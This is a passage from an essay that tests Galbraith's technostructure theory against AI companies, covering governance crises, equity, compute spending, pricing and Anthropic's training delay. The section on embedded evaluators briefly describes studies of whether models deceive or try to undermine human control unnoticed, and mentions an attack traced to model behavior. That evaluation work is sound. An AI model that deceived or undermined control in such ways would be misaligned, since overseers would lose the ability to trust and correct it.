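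Altman had his job back within five days of the dismissal. The new board consisted of the technology executive Bret Taylor, the economist Lawrence Summers and Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had voted against Altman. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

On one reading, this was a victory for the specialists. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not run an AI company without the people who built the AI. Business Standard observed that boards usually fear losing investors when a chief executive goes, whereas OpenAI's board faced losing 90 percent of the company's staff. This fits well with Galbraith's rule that power goes to whatever is hardest to replace.

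But Microsoft made the threat far more credible. Employees who resigned one at a time might have scattered among a dozen companies, breaking up the organization Galbraith thought so valuable. Microsoft offered to hire the whole team and could supply the computers they needed. Microsoft's position also depended on the staff. If they had stayed at OpenAI, it would have gained two executives and still had a damaged investment. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, credits Altman's return to both Microsoft and a workforce that OpenAI could not replace. This seems right, so the crisis is poor evidence that either the specialists or the investors could have prevailed alone.

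Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits, and was preparing to let them sell some to investors. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* mentioned a rumored valuation of $80 billion. Many employees could have lost a fortune if the company collapsed, which would help explain why nearly everyone signed the letter, including people whose skills were not especially scarce. But staff who left might have forfeited their units, unless Microsoft compensated them, so threatening to leave served their financial interest mainly if they expected the board to give way. Comparing employees who had a lot of equity with those who had little might help separate the motives, but more than nine in ten signed, which leaves very few non-signers to compare.

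The staff were also defending a chief executive. Galbraith thought that replacing the head of a mature corporation had no perceptible effect, but OpenAI's employees plainly disagreed. Advisor Perspectives' *OpenAI Exposes the Clash of Governing Money and Mission* (2023) doubted afterward that any board could oversee Altman and his "highly paid and devoted employees". The crisis is good evidence that a united staff can defeat its directors, but much weaker evidence that specialists can defeat their chief executive, since most of them supported him.

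### Specialists who are also shareholders

Galbraith's argument that specialists prefer growth to profit assumed that they lived on salaries. AI companies pay many of their researchers partly in shares or similar rights, which changes the calculation. Let w stand for an employee's salary and career prospects, s for the fraction of the company the employee owns, and V(x) for the value of the company under plan x. The employee's financial reward is roughly

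w + s·V(x).

For a salaried engineer at General Motors, s was close to zero. The imaginary company described earlier was worth $12 billion under its more profitable plan and $7 billion under its faster-growing one. A researcher who owned 0.01 percent of it would hold a stake worth $1.2 million under the first plan and $700,000 under the second. The extra $500,000 might well outweigh the promotions that faster growth would bring.

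Miliband had applied the same reasoning to the chairman of General Motors, but at an AI company it also applies to employees well below the chairman. These employees can have an owner's interest in the share price without comparable voting power, a combination Galbraith's theory did not provide for. Their behavior is also harder to interpret, because researchers who support an early release may be exercising technical judgment, seeking growth for their own organization or protecting the value of their shares. Equity doesn't remove their fear of ruin, however, because their jobs and much of their wealth still depend on one company.

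### Founders' votes and the power to dismiss

Anthropic has given formal control to its founders and a trust. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, described the Long-Term Benefit Trust as five people with no financial interest in the company. As time passed and the company raised money, they gained the right to choose more of the board, and eventually a majority. In its filing to go public, dated October 26, 2026, Anthropic confirmed that the trust elects most of the directors. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1 percent of the vote through a single share held by their company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. The vote lapses if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

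Galbraith expected owners to lose control as shareholding spread among more people, but Anthropic's founders have arranged to keep control even if they give away most of their shares. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also doesn't fit his theory, because its members can replace most of the board although they are neither owners nor employees.

Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, and Elon Musk controls xAI, which he founded. Neither company's directors could fire its founder, as OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman. Dissatisfied specialists can argue or leave, but the founder can decide how much weight to give their departure.

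These votes clearly fail Galbraith's test that owners be absent, but they don't prove that founders overrule their experts. Several of Anthropic's founders are AI researchers, so Galbraith could say of them, as he did of the Du Ponts, that they earned their influence inside the technostructure. Only a dispute between the founders and the company's other researchers would show whether votes or expertise counted for more.

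OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 comes closer to such a dispute, though the company and the researchers disagree about the reason for the firings. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust" after an investigation found they had broken policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

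If OpenAI's account is correct, it enforced a rule about confidential information, as any firm might, and did not overrule anyone's technical judgment. If the researchers are right, management removed specialists over how they informed an outside reviewer. Either way, the company could dismiss three of them and keep operating. In 2023, by contrast, more than 700 employees had acted together, and another employer was ready to hire them. Galbraith attributed power only to the group, so the dismissals are consistent with his theory. But they also show that the group's power gives little protection to a few members when most of their colleagues do not leave with them.

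### A petition to the government

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter seems to count against Galbraith's view that the technostructure runs the company, because employees who ran their companies would not need to petition Washington to influence the speed of their own work.

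Researchers who could persuade their own company to slow down might still petition for outside coordination. If the company slowed down alone, its rivals could continue, and it might lose customers and staff without making the world much safer. Only an agreement that also covered the rivals would solve the problem. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly calls for collective action among the leading companies together with government intervention. When employees and their employer both call for outside coordination, the petition doesn't prove that the employees lost an argument at work.

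The letter suggests that competition limits what specialists can achieve, whatever their standing inside the firm. It would be stronger evidence that they lack power inside their companies if the signers had first asked for something each company could do alone, such as giving safety staff a veto over releases, and been refused.

### Outside evaluators as a second group of experts

Galbraith held that only another group of specialists could properly review a group's decisions. AI companies have begun to admit outsiders who might do this. In October 2026, Anthropic announced it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as organizations that would work inside the company.

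The argument for letting outside reviewers into the companies resembles Galbraith's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders had usually tested a model shortly before its public release, after the company had made most of its decisions about it. The behavior behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Reviewers therefore needed the kind of access employees have.

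OpenAI's evaluators have some of that access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at the company investigating whether models try to undermine human control and whether anyone would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for behavior such as deception. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's arrangement looked much like contract work.

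The restrictions matter a lot if Galbraith was right that experts need regular meetings to judge one another's claims. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

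According to Mowshowitz, Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how these limits affect its conclusions.

Even complete access would not make these evaluators equivalent to Galbraith's second group, which could change the first group's decision. METR's staff at Anthropic know almost as much as insiders and can embarrass the company by publishing, but neither they nor OpenAI's evaluators have any announced power to stop a training run or a release.

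## Planning, competition or founders: what explains the companies' strategy

People outside an AI company can rarely see how it reaches a decision, but they can often see what it spends, what it charges and when it releases a model. The technostructure, competition and owner-control accounts lead to different predictions about these choices. Galbraith never wrote about AI companies, so the technostructure column below gives what his theory implies for them. Its entry on prices is based on his view that large firms in the same industry avoid price wars because these would endanger the earnings that keep outsiders from interfering in the firm's decisions.

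| Decision | Technostructure | Competition | Owner control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Long contracts, paid for from earnings; no bets that could ruin the firm | Matches rivals' spending, with outside money if necessary | Depends on how much risk the founder or investors will accept |
| Prices | Fairly stable | Fall when a rival sells something similar for less | Can stay low for years if the owner wants growth |
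| Release timing | Follows the specialists' judgment | Shifts when a rival releases a model | Follows the wishes of founders or investors |
| Restraint | Protects the firm's independence | Happens if rivals join in, if it costs little or if it attracts staff and customers | Happens if the owner wants it and can outvote objectors |

### Who pays for the compute

Anthropic has bought compute on a scale that looks like Galbraith's planning. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's November filing disclosed about $895.4 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic is also developing its own dedicated infrastructure because short-term compute contracts cost much more.

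Anthropic has so far secured its supply of computing power much better than the demand for its services. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, the company has committed at least $475 billion to cloud providers and must pay much of it however little its customers use. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had signed up for about $10.8 billion of future services, roughly $1 for every $44 Anthropic had promised the cloud providers. Anthropic now offers discounts to businesses that accept multi-year contracts with minimum payments, as Galbraith would expect a planner to do.

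The payment schedule shows how much depends on growth. *Anthropic更新招股书*, by the Chinese business journalist 吕 (2026), reports that about $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months to September 2027, and $447.5 billion in total by the end of 2030. That leaves about $378 billion for the last three and a quarter years, or $116 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, so revenue would have to rise by about 70 percent just to equal those payments. Some of them may never fall due, since $213.8 billion of the total carries termination rights or depends on conditions such as a partner finding finance. Even so, a technostructure that cared most about its own security would probably not bet on that much growth, though a company afraid of running short of compute while its rivals had plenty might.

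Anthropic fails Galbraith's condition that a firm's own earnings cover its investment. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, far more than its operations could have produced. It then raised another $81 billion by going public on November 19, the largest such offering on record. The $567 million operating loss it reported for the quarter is weaker evidence of dependence on outside money, because it included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

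Anthropic's financiers have few formal powers, although Galbraith's scarce-factor rule would seem to make them powerful. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the founders' controlling vote and a class of shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, that normally has no votes. Investors supplied record sums on these terms, which suggests that capital was not scarce for Anthropic in November 2026. If so, the rule did not imply that financiers would control the company.

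That could change quickly. Before the offering, some investors were reportedly valuing Anthropic at $1.5 trillion instead of $2 trillion, and OpenAI had reportedly cut a fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion. If funding became scarce, Anthropic's suppliers might also gain influence. At least $389.9 billion of its commitments are to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, and Alphabet and SpaceXAI train competing models. There is no public evidence that any of the four has used this position to direct Anthropic's plans.

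Google comes closer to Galbraith's independent corporation. Its parent, Alphabet, generated about $165 billion in cash from operations in 2025 and spent about $91 billion on capital investments, according to its annual results. But in February 2026 it forecast capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, more than its operations generated in 2025. It also sold bonds that month, including one that matures in a hundred years. Google could limit its spending to what it earns, which Anthropic can't do at its current scale, but Google too borrowed to expand.

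Google and Anthropic have both bought enormous amounts of compute, although Google's founders hold most of its votes and Anthropic's founders share formal control with a trust. This favors competition as the explanation, because the two companies should behave quite differently if ownership or financial independence determined spending. However, both companies' founders may simply have wanted the same thing.

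### Researchers, compute and automated research

Galbraith thought a good organization could manage with ordinary talent, but AI companies have bid for individual researchers as if they were irreplaceable. In July 2025 *The New York Times* reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years after he turned down half as much. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, a package that could be worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed that description. Tulloch declined the offer but joined Meta in October.

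The cost of compute helps explain such offers. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, or $19.4 billion a year at that rate. A researcher whose ideas made that compute 1 percent more productive would be worth about $194 million a year, three times the yearly value of Deitke's offer. Anthropic did not make that offer, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that expensive compute can raise researchers' pay.

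Deitke's high pay offer shows that he could choose his employer, but not that he had power over what Meta builds. Meta's founder could decide whether to make such offers at all. These offers fit the competition account best. They also count against Galbraith's view of talent, though less against his view of organization, because a company that hires a star may be hoping to attract the rest of a team.

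AI may now be making some research skills less scarce. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design experiments and learn from the results. Each of its eight tasks was an open-ended AI research problem, such as selecting training data. The model decided what to try, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. A run could last up to 120 hours and use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a powerful AI chip.

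Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two attempted each task with the same coding agent and limits, and the best human attempt became the baseline. The main measure is

compute multiplier = expert's compute ÷ model's compute,

where both figures are the compute needed to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2.

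Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, including computing time, while an expert cost $9,123. The quality of the final results rose more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months.

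Real research is messier than these tasks, which came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. They did not test whether models can choose problems worth solving. They found no newly invented component in the 540 model submissions they classified, but by the same standard the human experts invented nothing new either.

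If these results carry over to company research, Galbraith's rule implies that people who design routine experiments will lose some of their power. It would pass to whoever supplies what is still scarce, probably compute, the money to buy it and the judgment to choose problems. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that companies will probably reach the point in 2027 where they would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. If that happens, a threat by 700 employees to resign would no longer put as much pressure on a board as it did in 2023.

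Automated research could also weaken Galbraith's claim that only a second group of specialists can check the first. At the prices in *TasteVal*, an executive could commission about 32 AI runs for the cost of one expert run and compare their conclusions with those of the staff. Such cheap second opinions would give more power to the founder or chief executive who could order them. But the AI runs might all make the same errors, and someone would still have to recognize those errors, so the few people able to check AI research might become harder to replace.

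### Prices, releases and open-weight models

Galbraith's planners tried to keep prices steady, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have cut theirs repeatedly. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the changes. In June 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens (a token is a piece of text, often part of a word). Five weeks later it cut both prices by 80 percent because, according to its own chart of quality against cost, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, at the old price.

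DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so any company with suitable computers can run them. Several hosts can then sell the same model, which pushes its price toward the cost of running it. *Anthropic交表同日，OpenAI新模型价格砍半* (吕, 2026) attributes OpenAI's more aggressive price cuts since 2025 to such open models. On October 26, the day Anthropic filed to go public, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra at half its predecessor's price. A month earlier, the two companies had released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). The comparison with DeepSeek is good evidence that a rival affected OpenAI's price, though launches on the same day could be a coincidence.

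The evidence suggests that models that are good but not the best are becoming commodities, products so alike that customers choose by price. But OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, costs ten times as much per token as Terra, and many customers would be unlikely to pay that if the two were interchangeable. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, but its total revenue still grew by $5.4 billion. For now, a company can avoid the price war by keeping its models ahead of its rivals', which is a strong reason to keep spending on the next one.

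The technostructure account can partly explain the price cuts, because a firm that puts growth before profit would accept lower prices to win customers. A founder with enough votes might do the same. But neither account explains why the largest cut came where an open model was cheaper.

Rivals have also affected OpenAI's schedules. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". *The Wall Street Journal* reported that in December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman told staff it was a "code red" and postponed work on advertising and other products to focus on improving ChatGPT. Competition was the reason in both cases, but the chief executive gave the orders. Nothing public shows what OpenAI's specialists had recommended, so these cases don't show who was in charge.

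The evidence that competition shapes safety commitments comes mostly from the companies' written policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, and Anthropic's policy also takes rivals' models into account. There appears to be no public case in which either company weakened a particular safeguard and named a rival's release as the reason.

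### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his two main reasons, which were to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if safety work has not advanced enough by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

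A simple version of the competition account would not predict this delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to alignment and related work, which is a real sacrifice whatever happens to the schedule.

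But the delay may make little difference to how soon dangerous AI arrives. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thought the true figure was slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues, so much of the progress does too. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated that such waits would delay superintelligence by only 37 days, because researchers could meanwhile use the slightly worse previous model. These small effects fit the competition account, which allows companies to show restraint when it gives up little of their lead.

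Restraint can also help a company compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then take more interest in the same practices. If he is right, some safety work helps companies attract researchers, and the delay may have been partly a way to keep staff. Restraint could have this effect even if Amodei's motives were entirely sincere.

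The founders had enough votes to go ahead over shareholders' objections, but they don't seem to have needed those votes. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Other news may have caused the rise, but shareholders certainly didn't revolt. Investors had seemed more nervous in September, when shares in AI-related companies fell by as much as 13 percent after several chief executives called for a slowdown, according to Huxiu's *AI安全警示再升级* (2026).

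Specialists had asked for something similar in a July letter to the government. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people eventually signed, warned of "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic wrote that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, resigned in protest at the race between the companies, two months before he would have received a large award of shares. Amodei published his first call for a slowdown four days later, but the letter was already six weeks old, so the timing is weak evidence that Coxon's resignation prompted the call.

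Anthropic's founders and many of its specialists therefore wanted roughly the same thing. Evidence that the researchers had demanded the delay and Amodei had resisted would favor the technostructure account, while evidence that he had overruled objections from the pretraining teams would favor owner control. No dispute of either kind is public. The delay is evidence that Anthropic had some freedom from competition, but not of who inside the company used that freedom.

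### The government as partner and opponent

Galbraith expected large firms and the state to become close partners, and some evidence supports this. In January 2025 Altman joined President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a private data-center venture with a planned investment of $500 billion. That July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These contracts are small compared with the companies' spending on compute, so the government is a much less important customer for them than the air force was for the aircraft makers Galbraith described. Its support for building data centers and its power to regulate probably matter more to the companies than its purchases.

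The companies also want to help shape the rules. According to Huxiu, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began private talks in July 2026 about a body to set industry standards, but had not agreed by mid-September. Amodei wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry body like FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers, while Altman wanted the companies to start on their own. Strict rules might protect all three from smaller competitors, as both the technostructure and competition accounts would predict. Competition alone is less able to explain their disagreement, because all three compete in the same market. The disagreement may reflect their leaders' beliefs or their different businesses.

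Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a clearer exception to Galbraith's partnership. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on September 25 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

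Galbraith expected the state's dependence on a company's experts to bring the state and the company together, but here the government treated that dependence as a threat. A company that put its own security and growth first, as Galbraith's technostructure does, would have had good reason to give way. So would a company concerned only with its rivals, since they could take the Pentagon's business. Anthropic's refusal fits owner control better than the other two accounts. It doesn't rule out the technostructure's influence, since Anthropic's researchers might have objected or left if its founders had accepted the government's terms.
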